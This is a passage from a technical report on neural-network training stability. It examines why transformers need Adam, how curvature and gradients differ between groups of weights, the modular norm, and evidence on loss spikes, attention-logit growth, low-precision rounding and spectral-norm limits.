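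The result for a third network in the experiment suggests that the attention formula matters more than the mixture of blocks. This network was also a post-norm transformer, but it used LipsFormer's cosine-similarity attention, which cancels the effect of doubling the query, key and value matrices. Its sensitivity grew even more slowly through the layers than the ResNet's, although it alternated attention and feed-forward blocks like the other transformer.

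The measured values are also only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants. Each input had 1,024 positions with 1,024 features, or about a million entries. A random disturbance typically has a cosine of about 0.001 with any given direction in that space, so if a network strongly stretches only one direction, a hundred samples would underestimate its constant by a factor of several hundred. The transformer's true constant must be at least as large as its measured value, but the ResNet's could be far above 1,000.

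Overflow depends on the size of individual entries, so a sensitivity above 65,504 need not cause overflow during training, although Qi and colleagues also expect it to. If a backward signal of length 65,504 is spread evenly over a million entries, each entry is only about 65.5.

### Curvature that differs between groups of weights

Measurements of curvature test the claim about learning rates more directly. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first compared the eigenvalues of the whole Hessian across architectures. These looked much the same for convolutional networks, on which SGD performs as well as Adam, and for transformers, on which SGD performs much worse.

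They then divided the weights into groups, such as the embedding or the query matrix of one layer, and examined the part of the Hessian that belongs to each group. In VGG16, a convolutional network, the groups had similar eigenvalue distributions. In BERT, a transformer for language, the embedding, attention and feed-forward groups had very different ones. To score a network, Zhang and colleagues averaged the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, over all pairs of groups before training:

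| Network | Average difference between groups |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 and VGG16 | about 0.1 |
| GPT-2, starting from pretrained weights | 19 |
| MLP-mixer | 35 |
| BERT | 53 |
| GPT-2, starting from random weights | 83 |
| Vision transformer | 286 |

The usual Jensen–Shannon distance never exceeds 1, so these scores must be on some other scale, and only their relative sizes are informative. SGD fell further behind Adam as the score rose.

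MLP-mixer, an image network without attention, has blocks made mainly of linear layers, so the definition by Qi and colleagues would make it homogeneous. Yet its parameter groups differ greatly in curvature, and SGD lags behind Adam on it. Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the layers of a small network for handwritten digits. As the layers became less alike, SGD's best accuracy fell further behind Adam's. Differences in curvature therefore matter even when every block has the same form.

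Their clearest demonstration uses two quadratic losses with the same nine eigenvalues, divided differently among three groups of weights. A group's condition number is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

| Arrangement | Eigenvalues in each group | Condition number of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike groups | (1, 2, 3), (99, 100, 101), (4998, 4999, 5000) | 3, 1.02, 1.0004 |
| Similar groups | (1, 99, 4998), (2, 100, 4999), (3, 101, 5000) | 4998, 2500, 1667 |

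With one learning rate, the worst-case speed of gradient descent depends only on the overall condition number. This is 5,000 for both the similar and the unlike groups, so shrinking the error a thousandfold takes about 17,000 steps in either case. If each group has its own rate, the unlike groups need only about 10 steps, while the similar groups still need about 17,000 because each contains both steep and flat directions. In the experiments, gradient descent was far slower than Adam on the unlike groups and about as fast on the similar ones.

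Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem about a version of Adam whose divisors stay fixed at their initial values. The number of steps it needs is at most proportional to r times the largest condition number of any group, where r depends on the starting point. In two thirds of their simulations with unlike groups, r was no more than 1,000. They conclude that Adam could be about five times faster than gradient descent, but this estimate assumes that the largest group condition number is 1. It is 3, which reduces the estimated advantage to less than twofold. They also note that differences between groups are only one cause of SGD's poor performance.

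In transformers, sharpness varies more with a block's type than with its depth. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports a consistent order of sharpness among block types in GPT-2, but no consistent pattern from layer to layer. Its method therefore sets a learning rate for each block type based on that type's sharpness, and leaves the rate of the sharpest type unchanged.

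### Gradients that differ between groups

Curvature matters most in the directions an optimiser moves. SGD moves each group of weights in proportion to its gradient, so groups with large gradients make up most of the step. Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, found that in RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, these groups also tended to have the largest curvature. The number of weights in a group showed no such relation to its curvature.

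They compared SGD with sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. Their bounds on the number of training steps depend on averages of the groups' curvatures. Each group counts in proportion to its share of the squared gradient in the bound for SGD, and its share of the weights in the bound for sign descent.

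For example, suppose one group has 10% of the weights, a gradient of length 10 and curvature 100, while the other has 90% of the weights, a gradient of length 1 and curvature 1. The averages are

SGD: (100/101) × 100 + (1/101) × 1 ≈ 99

sign descent: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9

The limit for SGD is about nine times higher. If the steep group had 90% of the weights instead, the second average would be 90.1, and sign descent would have almost no advantage.

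The comparison somewhat favours sign descent. Tomihari and Sato measure progress by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for sign descent, and by the gradient's Euclidean length for SGD. With their targets, any gradient small enough to pass SGD's test also passes the test for sign descent, but not vice versa.

One analysis traces part of the imbalance in gradient sizes to the position of normalisation. Each normalisation layer divides by the standard deviation σ of its input, and in post-norm transformers, variations in 1/σ multiply along the main path. Before training, the Gini coefficient of the gradient sizes was 0.94 for a post-norm RoBERTa and 0.88 for a pre-norm version, where 0 means all the sizes are equal and a value near 1 means a few dominate. Moving the normalisation layers therefore reduces the imbalance but leaves most of it.

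When Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, SGD lowered the training loss much more slowly than Adam, even with gradient clipping and various learning-rate schedules. Clipping shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, so it leaves the imbalance between them unchanged. On some other language tasks SGD eventually reached a similar loss, and it successfully fine-tuned a vision transformer. The vision result is compatible with the very high score for a vision transformer in the table, because Zhang and colleagues found that training reduces the differences between groups.

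### Sources of the differences

*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026), which summarizes a thesis by the lead author of *Why Transformers Need Adam*, draws on later work that attributes the differences between blocks partly to the softmax in attention and partly to imbalanced data. Some words appear far more often than others in ordinary text. If one word appears in a tenth of the training examples and another in a thousandth, the curvature for the first word's embedding, averaged over the data, will be roughly a hundred times larger than for the second's.

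A Lipschitz constant doesn't reflect the difference in frequency between rare and common words, because it depends on the most sensitive input, regardless of how often that input occurs. When a rare word does appear, its embedding may affect the output as strongly as a common word's.

Zhang tracked the Hessian of a small transformer with a vocabulary of 256 tokens whose frequencies were similarly unequal. In the embedding layer, the size of each token's curvature was related to its frequency from the start. In the output layer, the curvature began roughly equal across tokens and became unequal only during training.

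The thesis makes more cautious claims about convolutional networks than the earlier work did. Separate learning rates for separate weights help most when the Hessian is nearly block-diagonal, meaning that the curvature linking different groups of weights is small. Zhang had not checked whether this holds in convolutional networks, because doing so would require training very large ones. Why Adam has no advantage on convolutional networks is, according to Zhang, still largely an open question.

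### How Adam evens out the blocks

Adam divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so multiplying all of a block's gradients by 1,000 leaves the block's updates unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the divisor. Under SGD, the same change makes the updates 1,000 times larger. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend Adam for networks with unlike blocks.

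They also derive a limit on the update. Suppose a gradient g arrives that is far larger than anything before it. With averaging constants β₁ and β₂, the averaged gradient is about (1 − β₁)g and the averaged square is (1 − β₂)g². Before multiplication by the learning rate, the size of the update is therefore about

(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂)

With the default values 0.9 and 0.999, this is √10, or about 3.2. A steady gradient gives an update of 1.

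The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an upper limit on the update of √10/√(1 − β₁²/β₂), or about 7.3, rather than √10. The update approaches this limit if the gradient keeps the same sign and grows by 11% at every step. Qi and colleagues' formula also gives too low a limit for other settings. With β₂ = 0.95, it gives a range of −0.447 to 0.447, but a steady gradient produces an update of 1. Even so, no gradient, however large, can move a weight by more than a small multiple of the learning rate.

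Most of Adam's benefit may come from balancing groups of weights rather than treating every weight separately. In the quadratic example with unlike groups, Adam's initial divisors made the condition number within each group 7 to 19 times larger, but Adam was still much faster than gradient descent overall. Zhang and colleagues later designed Adam-mini, which keeps one divisor for each row of a weight matrix, or for each attention head in the case of queries and keys. According to the thesis, Adam-mini performs as well as Adam or better and uses about half the memory for the running averages.

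Blocks can affect the output by different amounts even when all their weights move by a similar amount. The gradient of a weight matrix for one example is the product of a column and a row, δxᵀ, so its signs form a regular pattern. If each entry of an n × n matrix changes by η in that pattern, the update has spectral norm nη. At the same learning rate, the update can therefore change the output of a 1,024-unit layer 16 times as much as the output of a 64-unit layer.

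Muon deals with this by making the singular values of each weight matrix's update nearly equal, which keeps the update's spectral norm fixed. Zhang recommends applying it to each attention head's query and key weights separately, because the heads work in parallel and can differ in curvature. According to the thesis, two Chinese language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, use this version.

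Engineers can also set the rates by trial and error. *Decoupled Relative Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) found that updates to different parts of a transformer, before scaling by the learning rate, followed different patterns during training. Tuning a separate rate for each component improved performance and stability. The speedup was larger for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks.

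### The modular norm

*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* calculates the relative step sizes from the architecture instead. It measures each block's update by how much that update can change the network's output. The method treats a network as a collection of modules. Each module computes M(w, x) from its weights w and input x, and has a norm for measuring changes to its weights, a sensitivity μ and a mass m.

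A module is well-normed if small changes Δw and Δx satisfy

‖change in output due to Δw‖ ≤ ‖Δw‖_M

‖change in output due to Δx‖ ≤ μ ‖Δx‖

where the subscript M marks the module's own norm. In other words, its parameter Lipschitz constant is at most 1 in that norm, and its input Lipschitz constant is at most μ. The norm depends on the type of module:

| Module | Norm for an update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
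| Linear layer | spectral norm | any input direction may occur |
| Embedding | length of the longest column | each token uses only its own column |
| Convolution | largest spectral norm among the filter's matrices | each position in the filter has its own matrix |

The method measures vectors by their RMS size. Fixed scale factors give all three modules a sensitivity of 1. For a linear layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the factor is √(d_out/d_in). The conditions hold if the weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and the input has RMS size at most 1.

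If module 1 feeds into module 2, their masses add up to m = m₁ + m₂ and their sensitivities multiply to μ₁μ₂, as in the product bound. The norm of the combined update is the larger of

μ₂ (m/m₁) ‖Δw₁‖ and (m/m₂) ‖Δw₂‖

The factor μ₂ appears because a change in module 1's output must pass through module 2. If S is the combined norm of the weight change, the output changes by at most μ₂‖Δw₁‖ + ‖Δw₂‖. The first term is at most (m₁/m)S and the second at most (m₂/m)S, so their sum is at most S, as required for the combined module to be well-normed. Each module's mass therefore sets the most it can add to the total change.

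When modules are side by side, their sensitivities add, and the norm has the same form without μ₂. Applying these rules repeatedly gives a norm for the whole network.

### A two-block example

If two blocks each have a single weight, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10, and the input is 1, the output is w₂w₁ = 10 and the blocks' sensitivities are 1 and 10. With equal masses, the modular norm of an update is the larger of 20|Δw₁| and 2|Δw₂|. A step of size 0.1 therefore allows a change of 0.005 in w₁ and 0.05 in w₂, and each changes the output by 0.05.

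If both weights moved by 0.05 instead, w₁ would change the output by 0.5 and w₂ by only 0.05. With masses of 3 and 1, the step allows the weights to move by 0.0075 and 0.025, which changes the output by 0.075 and 0.025, the same three-to-one ratio as the masses.

### Curvature in the modular norm

The same approach gives a limit on curvature. Each module has three sharpness constants: α limits its second derivatives with respect to the weights, γ those with respect to the input, and β the mixed ones. A linear layer has α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0, because it is linear in its weights and in its input but multiplies the two together. For module 1 followed by module 2, with p₁ = m₁/m and p₂ = m₂/m, the constants are

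α = p₁²α₁/μ₂ + p₂²α₂ + 2p₁p₂β₂/μ₂ + p₁²γ₂/μ₂²

β = p₁β₁ + μ₁p₂β₂ + μ₁p₁γ₂/μ₂

γ = μ₂γ₁ + μ₁²γ₂

For modules side by side, α = p₁²α₁ + p₂²α₂, β = p₁β₁ + p₂β₂ and γ = γ₁ + γ₂.

In the example with equal masses, only the third term of α is nonzero, so α = 2 × ½ × ½ × 1/10 = 0.05. The curvature can add at most ½ × 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.00025 to the change in the output. This bound equals Δw₁Δw₂ = 0.005 × 0.05, the part of the change that the first-order estimate misses.

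Suppose the loss, as a function of the network's output, has slope at most σ and curvature at most τ. Then, as a function of the weights, it has a smoothness constant of at most σα + τ in the modular norm. With squared error and an output within 1 of its target, this bound is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 in the example. In the ordinary Euclidean norm, the sharpness at a perfect fit is 1² + 10² = 101. The modular figure is smaller because the modular norm already allows for the greater effect of w₁.

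The paper applies these rules to a residual network of N blocks that uses the weighted average (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)f(x). If f has sensitivity 1, the network's α is at most the value of α + β + γ/3 for f, regardless of depth.

Cross-entropy is harder to handle because τ can be as large as half the number of classes when outputs are measured by their RMS size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 25,000. The paper suggests setting τ to 1 if updates are unlikely to point in the worst direction. A more cautious choice is the square root of the number of classes, which assumes that the outputs are distributed roughly like standard Gaussian noise, as they may be before training. The paper notes that both assumptions may be dubious.

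### Learning rates that transfer between sizes

The method takes the update from Adam or SGD, rescales each module's part to its allotted size, and multiplies the result by the learning rate. The gradient still determines the direction of the update but not how far each module moves, so the steps don't shrink when the gradient does. In the experiments, the learning rate fell steadily to zero.

The paper tested whether a learning rate tuned on a small network still works on a larger one. With rescaled updates, the best rate stayed roughly the same as width and depth increased for GPT-style language models, image classifiers based on linear layers, and convolutional ResNets. The best rates for ordinary Adam and SGD transferred less well. Rescaled Adam matched or outperformed ordinary Adam, and rescaled SGD often came close to Adam, even on language models. This supports the view that ordinary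 SGD struggles with transformers partly because it steps too far in some blocks and too little in others.

Part of the improvement came from the architecture. The GPT-style model used the lopsided average, attention scaled by 1/d and orthogonal initial weights, and ordinary Adam transferred better on it than on a standard version. The advantage of rescaling was also less clear for depth than for width.

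The user still has to choose the masses. The best results came from giving the input and output layers a mass of 1 each and all the blocks together a fixed total, about 5 for the language models. The input layer then has a seventh of the total mass, however many blocks there are. If every block had a mass of 1, the input layer's share in a 48-block network would fall to a fiftieth. In tests on image classifiers, letting the total grow with depth worked much worse than fixing it. The best total varied between architectures, but a value tuned on a small model also worked well on a larger one. In one test, the rescaling added about 23% to the training time.

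The norm is only as accurate as the sensitivities assigned to the modules. If every layer in a chain of 50 had a sensitivity of 2, the formula would divide the first layer's update by 2⁴⁹, even if the layers actually stretched different directions and magnified changes far less. The paper avoids this by designing every block to have sensitivity 1. Some of the assigned sensitivities are approximations. ReLU is assigned 1/√2, which suits typical inputs but not the worst case, and layer normalisation is assigned 1, which is roughly right only if its inputs already have an RMS size near 1.

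The weights can also outgrow their assigned sensitivities, because the method limits each update but not the total growth of the weights. In the two-block example, if w₂ grew to 20 while its assigned sensitivity stayed at 10, the permitted change in w₁ would affect the output twice as much as intended.

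## What happens to sensitivity in runs that become unstable?

In many failed runs, one part of the network, most often the attention logits or the output layer, becomes more sensitive before the loss rises. Stopping this growth in experiments tends to prevent the failure, so the growth is probably a cause as well as a symptom. Sensitivity usually grows over many training steps, not from layer to layer, and the overall gradient norm gives little warning of a loss spike. Chance also matters, because runs with identical settings can end differently.

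### Attention logits and attention entropy

Training failures in large models are expensive to repeat, so Wortsman and colleagues (2023) reproduced them in small transformers by raising the learning rate. They studied the attention logits and the output logits, both of which can grow until the loss diverges. The output logits are the scores that the final layer gives to every token in the vocabulary.

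Large attention logits make softmax concentrate its weight on a few tokens. A gap of 10 between two logits gives one token about 22,000 times the weight of the other. Zhai and colleagues (2023) called this attention entropy collapse. The entropy of a row of attention weights is −Σ p log p, which is about 4.6 when 100 tokens share the weight equally and 0 when one token has all of it.

In *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights responsible for this collapse. They trained ViT-base, a vision transformer with 12 blocks and 86 million parameters, and tracked 15 norms of its weights, activations and gradients. Without warmup, the spectral norm of the query-key product W_QᵀW_K rose gradually, then jumped to about 200,000 when the loss diverged. In a successful run, it rose to a moderate level and fluctuated there.

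A query-key product with norm 200,000 is extreme. In the earlier example of an attention head whose keys have 64 entries and whose tokens have length 27.7, it allows attention logits of up to about 19 million.

Attention entropy was close to zero in some healthy models as well as in crashed ones, so low entropy alone did not predict a crash. In those healthy models, each token attended almost entirely to itself, so the attention matrix was close to the identity and the block behaved like a linear layer. In crashed models, many tokens attended to the same few tokens, which made the attention matrix low-rank as well as sparse. The second pattern is more sensitive to input changes. With 196 tokens, fixed attention weights and an identity value matrix, the Lipschitz constant is 1 if every token attends only to itself and √196 = 14 if every token attends to the same one.

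Qi and colleagues trace the crash to spectral energy concentration, meaning that a few singular values account for nearly all of the squared size of W_QᵀW_K. If 64 singular values were equal, the top four would hold 6% of the total. In the crashed model, fewer than ten directions held almost everything. The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop:

1. The tokens entering a block become similar, so the token matrix X has low rank.
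2. The gradient for the query-key product is XRXᵀ, where R is the gradient for the logits. It therefore has low rank too, and the updates concentrate on a few directions.
3. The product grows in those directions, and the attention matrix becomes sparse and low-rank.
4. The block's outputs mix the same few tokens, so the next block receives even more similar inputs.

The query and key matrices also speed up each other's growth, because the gradient for each contains the other. The paper's theorem covers only the third step. It shows that if X and the query-key product both have low rank, and the product's leading singular values are large, the attention matrix is very likely to be sparse and low-rank. The paper bases its claim that training then crashes on the observed runs.

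### A cap on relative updates

To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues limited how fast the weights could grow. If W is a weight matrix and U is the optimiser's update before multiplication by the learning rate η, then

‖W − ηU‖ ≤ ‖W‖ + η‖U‖

in spectral norm. Whenever η‖U‖ exceeds τ‖W‖, their method lowers the learning rate for that matrix until the two are equal. One step can then increase the matrix's norm by at most a fraction τ, which they set to about 0.004 or 0.005. They estimate both norms with up to three rounds of power iteration.

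The cap limits how fast a matrix's norm can grow, but not how large it can become. At τ = 0.004, a matrix needs at least 174 steps to double its norm. If the query and key matrices both grow at the maximum rate, their product can still become 10,000 times larger in about 1,150 steps.

The table compares the method with AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The ordinary AdamW runs crashed without warmup.

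| Model | AdamW with warmup | Capped AdamW, no warmup |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-base, accuracy | 80.22% | 80.58% |
| ViT-large, accuracy | 81.65% | 81.82% |
| Swin-S, accuracy | 83.02% | 83.14% |
| Swin-B, accuracy | 83.48% | 83.44% |
| GPT-2 small, loss | 2.848 | 2.840 |

The cap therefore replaced warmup without clearly hurting performance. It never took effect in the later epochs, which suggests that the risk of a crash came early in training. These results support the view that rapid weight growth causes the crashes, but they don't show that the query-key product specifically is responsible, because the cap applies to other weight matrices as well. Like warmup, the cap also makes early steps smaller, which would help prevent crashes under several explanations.

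### How training moves the Lipschitz constant

Weight norms change at every step, and Luo, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks*, give an equation for how the product bound changes with them. They treat stochastic gradient descent as a continuous process in which each step takes a time η. For one layer whose weight matrix has spectral norm K,

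dK/K = (μ + κ) dt + λ · dB

where dB is random noise with mean zero. The three terms are:

- **Drift, μ.** This is −uᵀGv/K, where G is the average gradient and u and v are the singular vectors for the largest singular value. It is positive when gradient descent increases the matrix's stretch in the direction it already stretches most.
- **Diffusion, λ.** This is the gradient noise from random batches in the same direction, multiplied by √η/K. It moves the norm up or down at random.
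- **Noise-curvature term, κ.** This combines the gradient noise with the curvature of the spectral norm as a function of the weights. It is never negative.

The third term arises because noise that averages zero still raises the spectral norm on average. For example, if a diagonal matrix has diagonal entries 2 and 1, changing its top-right entry from 0 to either 0.1 or −0.1 raises the norm by about 0.003. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 1.9, the increase is about 0.021, so noise has more effect when the two largest singular values are close together.

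For a whole network, the logarithm of the product bound is the sum of the logarithms of the layers' norms. If μ and κ now stand for sums over the layers, and λ² for the sum of the layers' squared diffusion terms, the logarithm changes by

(μ + κ − ½λ²) dt + λ dW

where dW is again random noise.

Luo and colleagues tested the equation on a five-layer convolutional network trained on the CIFAR image datasets for 39,000 steps with a batch size of 256. They recorded the gradient of each example in the batch, calculated the three terms and added up the changes. The result closely matched the measured bound, including in runs with batch normalisation, weight decay and other regularisation. This tests whether the three terms account for changes in the bound, but it doesn't forecast those changes, because the calculation needs gradients from the run itself.

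In a longer run of 344,370 steps, which continued after the network had nearly fitted its data, the drift had the largest effect overall. The noise-curvature term was typically about a tenth as large, but it persisted, and the bound was still rising slowly at the end. If the loss on every training example approaches zero, the gradient noise also vanishes and the growth could level off, so Luo and colleagues' argument doesn't establish their conclusion that the bound grows without limit.

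The equation covers plain SGD, not Adam, and assumes that the gradient noise in different layers is unrelated. It also describes the product bound, which can rise much faster than a network's real sensitivity. The experiments show slow growth in small networks that trained successfully, so they don't explain why a run suddenly becomes unstable.

### A case close to exploding gradients

The product bound describes real gradients only if neighbouring layers stretch the same directions. *MSign* (2026) reports a failure in which the layers of a small transformer moved towards this condition. The model was a modified NanoGPT, a compact language-model program, and its initial weight scale and learning rate were within the usual ranges.

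In the failed run, the stable rank of the weight matrices in the early layers fell sharply around step 20,000, and the gradient norm began to explode. A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them, so it is 100 for a matrix with 100 equal singular values and close to 1 if one is much larger than the rest. The Jacobians of adjacent layers also became more aligned before and during the explosion.

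A fall in stable rank and a rise in alignment both make exploding gradients more likely. If the sum of the squared singular values stays the same, a fall in stable rank from 100 to 4 raises the spectral norm fivefold. Greater alignment brings the norm of the network's Jacobian closer to the product of the layers' spectral norms. The sequence fits the theory well, but the evidence is a correlation. The paper also plots the gradient norm against training steps, which doesn't directly show whether gradients grow across depth. That growth would be visible in the backward signal at each layer within a single step.

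### Does the gradient norm give warning?

If growing sensitivity enlarges the gradients, engineers might hope to use them to predict a spike. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, tested this on its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters and trained for 450,000 steps in two phases.

The team measured how far the loss rose above its recent median, in units of its typical fluctuation. A spike began when the rise exceeded 5 units and ended once it had stayed below 2 for three steps. The engineers often restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint, so they also counted spikes on the stretches of training they had discarded:

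| Phase | Spikes on the final path | Spikes on discarded stretches | Returns to before the latest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (210,000 steps) | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 2 (240,000 steps) | 71 | 38 | 11 |

They then estimated how the chance of a spike depended on the gradient norm in the preceding steps, allowing for recent spikes and restarts. When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher in the last ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably improve the prediction. They note that the rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

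Even this signal is weak in practice. The final path in phase 1 had about one spike per 2,500 steps. When the gradient norm is two standard deviations above average, the rate would be roughly one in 700, so most alarms based on the norm would be false.

The finding doesn't rule out rising sensitivity. The gradient norm is a single number for the whole model, so the attention logits in one head could grow for thousands of steps without noticeably changing it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, also argue that no single measurement is reliable. In their experiments, several signals drifted together before training collapsed, but the researchers identified the pattern only afterwards.

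### Triggers and susceptibility

One stretch of the K2-Horizon run suggests that a spike isn't caused only by the batch in use when it begins. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The engineers resumed ten times from step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked within a few steps of it. When the engineers went back to step 196,000, the new run passed the same point without a spike, although spikes returned a few hundred steps later. If the replay used the same batches, the weights or the optimiser's running averages must have made the difference.

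Comparisons between the smaller models support this. The 7B and 32B models (named for their billions of parameters) received identical batches at every step, but the 7B model had 509 spikes, including those on discarded stretches, and the 32B model had 105. Depth can't explain the difference, because the 7B model was shallower, with 36 layers against 64. The 7B model also had twice the learning rate, but learning rate alone doesn't determine the number of spikes, because the 3.7B and 36B models shared their batches and learning rate yet had 226 and 33 spikes, respectively.

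In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) experimentally separated what triggers a loss spike from what makes a run susceptible to one. They trained language models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at unusually high learning rates. All the models used query-key normalisation, which removed growing attention logits as a source of failure.

Some of these models had fast loss spikes and then recovered. A few tokens caused most of each spike. On the worst-predicted token, the loss was 610 and the largest output logit was 782. Replacing the last word-piece of the preceding text with a comma cut these to 12.7 and 95. This shows how strongly the output depended on that word-piece, though it doesn't measure a Lipschitz constant, because swapping a token is a discrete change.

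Removing the triggers didn't solve the problem. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with extreme losses eliminated the major spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping a high-loss batch and restoring an earlier optimiser state only postponed the next spike. Adding learnable gains to the normalisation layers worked much better. All five runs with gains trained smoothly, while the matched runs without them had spiked on the same random seeds. A particular token or batch may therefore trigger a spike, but only in a model that is already susceptible.

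### When rounding turns growth into failure

Chen and colleagues found another kind of failure, even in models with learnable gains. A run could appear stable for most of training, but then its loss rose and never recovered. They call these failures time-bomb spikes, but under this report's definitions they are divergences.

The output logits grew before these runs became unstable. The output layer computes z = Eh, where h is the final activation vector and E has one row per token in the vocabulary. With cross-entropy, the gradient for E is (p − y)hᵀ, where p contains the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The entries of p and y each sum to one, so every column of this gradient sums to zero, and plain gradient descent leaves the average row of E unchanged. Adam divides each entry by a different number, so the columns of its update no longer sum to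 zero and the average row drifts.

This drift adds the same number to every logit. In exact arithmetic, that doesn't change the softmax output, so the predictions and the gradients passed back to h stay the same. But the drift can increase the spectral norm of E, and with it the product bound on the logits' sensitivity.

In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but with rounding it can. Between 512 and 1,024, BF16 can represent only multiples of 4. Suppose two logits are 0 and 1, so that one token is 2.7 times as likely as the other. If drift adds 600 to both, BF16 rounds 600 and 601 to the same value, and the tokens become equally likely.

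To test whether rounding caused the divergence, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, changing only the precision of the output layer. They used five random seeds for each setting:

| Output layer | Output logits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | grew | stable |
| 32-bit stored weights, BF16 calculations | grew | diverged late |
| BF16 throughout | grew | diverged earliest |

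In the two BF16 settings, the rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Logit growth alone was not enough to cause divergence, since the logits also grew in the stable runs. Low precision alone was not enough either, because three different methods of limiting the growth all prevented failure with BF16 calculations, including one that trained only the output layer with SGD and momentum. Chen and colleagues caution that results at such high learning rates may not fully transfer to larger models in ordinary training.

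### Noisy data and identical settings

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, measured how often adding random tokens to clean text makes a training run diverge. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, usually with 20 random seeds per setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps.

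Two of four example runs with identical settings, 1.3 billion parameters and 15% noise, diverged. With 540 million parameters, no run diverged at 30% noise, all 20 diverged at 70%, and the rates at intermediate noise levels fell in between. None of the 20 runs on clean data diverged at any model size.

These results weaken the evidence from single runs. If half of all runs fail by chance, a remedy that has no effect will appear to work in a quarter of comparisons between one run with it and one without. Even 20 seeds leave some doubt, because a setting that fails 10% of the time would produce no failures in 20 runs about 12% of the time.

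Depth increased the risk of divergence much more than width did. At only 5% noise, 15% of runs diverged for a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters. This fits the heuristic that deeper networks are less stable, though it doesn't show that gradients grew from layer to layer.

Zhang and colleagues also compared noise with high learning rates, using the largest attention logit at step 1,000. With high learning rates and clean data, settings in which some runs diverged had values above about 4,000. Wortsman and colleagues had reported a threshold of 10,000 at step 2,000, in longer runs with a longer warmup. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800, and the values never reached 4,000, even when every run diverged. The 4,000 and 1,800 thresholds both held across several model sizes. They apply to settings, not to single runs, because a stable run could also exceed them if other runs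 in the same setting diverged.

Noisy runs also had smaller weight norms than runs that failed because of high learning rates. Luo and colleagues similarly found that randomly changing more of the labels on handwritten digits lowered the product bound. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but together the results suggest that noise can destabilise training without unusually large weights.

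Noise in the data seems to have caused divergence at least partly through attention, since query-key normalisation greatly reduced the attention logits and eliminated every divergence, even at 70% noise. Cleaning the data still gave the lowest loss on ordinary text, because noise also harmed the runs that didn't diverge.

### Which failures are exploding gradients?

Several causes can combine in one failure, so the table lists what the evidence best supports for each case.

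| Case | Main kind of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer in *MSign* | probably exploding gradients | layers aligned as the gradient norm grew |
| Vision transformer without warmup | growth over steps | query-key product grew; capping updates prevented the crash |
| Language models with high learning rates | growth over steps | attention logits passed a threshold early in training |
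| Fast spikes | susceptibility that builds up over steps, with data as the trigger | skipping batches only delayed the spikes |
| Late divergence in BF16 | numerical error after growth over steps | logits grew at every precision, but the 32-bit runs stayed stable |
| Language models with added noise | data effect, partly through attention | failures rose with noise; query-key normalisation prevented them |
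| K2-Horizon spikes | unknown | the gradient norm rose only in the last ten steps |

The vision transformer also showed some signs of exploding gradients. Its gradients became very large and differed much more between blocks than in a successful run. But Qi and colleagues trace the crash to weights that had grown over many steps, so exploding gradients may have been a late stage of the failure.

To classify the K2-Horizon spikes, researchers would need the backward signal at each layer and the attention and output logits for the steps before each spike. The team has released intermediate checkpoints, training data and code for all six models, so others could rerun parts of the training and record these values. The 7B model would be a practical place to start, since it had 403 spikes on its final path and takes far less compute to run than the largest model.

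## Does limiting the Lipschitz constant keep training stable?

Limiting the spectral norms of a network's weight matrices often keeps training stable, and sometimes lets engineers train networks without normalisation layers. But it rarely gives a useful bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. One transformer trained stably with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is far too large to explain the stability.

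### Methods and their guarantees

Most methods change a matrix's singular values after each training step. The table shows what each method does to a matrix with singular values 4, 3 and 1, with a target norm of 2 where the method needs one.

| Method | New singular values | Guaranteed limit on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 1% | 3.96, 2.97, 0.99 | depends on the optimiser |
| Spectral weight decay of 1% (largest value only) | 3.96, 3, 1 | none fixed in advance |
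| Spectral normalisation (rescales the whole matrix) | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 2, if the estimate of the norm is exact |
| Orthogonal weights, scaled to the target | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Singular-value capping | 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Spectral hammer (resets the largest value only) | 2, 3, 1 | none, because other values can exceed the target |

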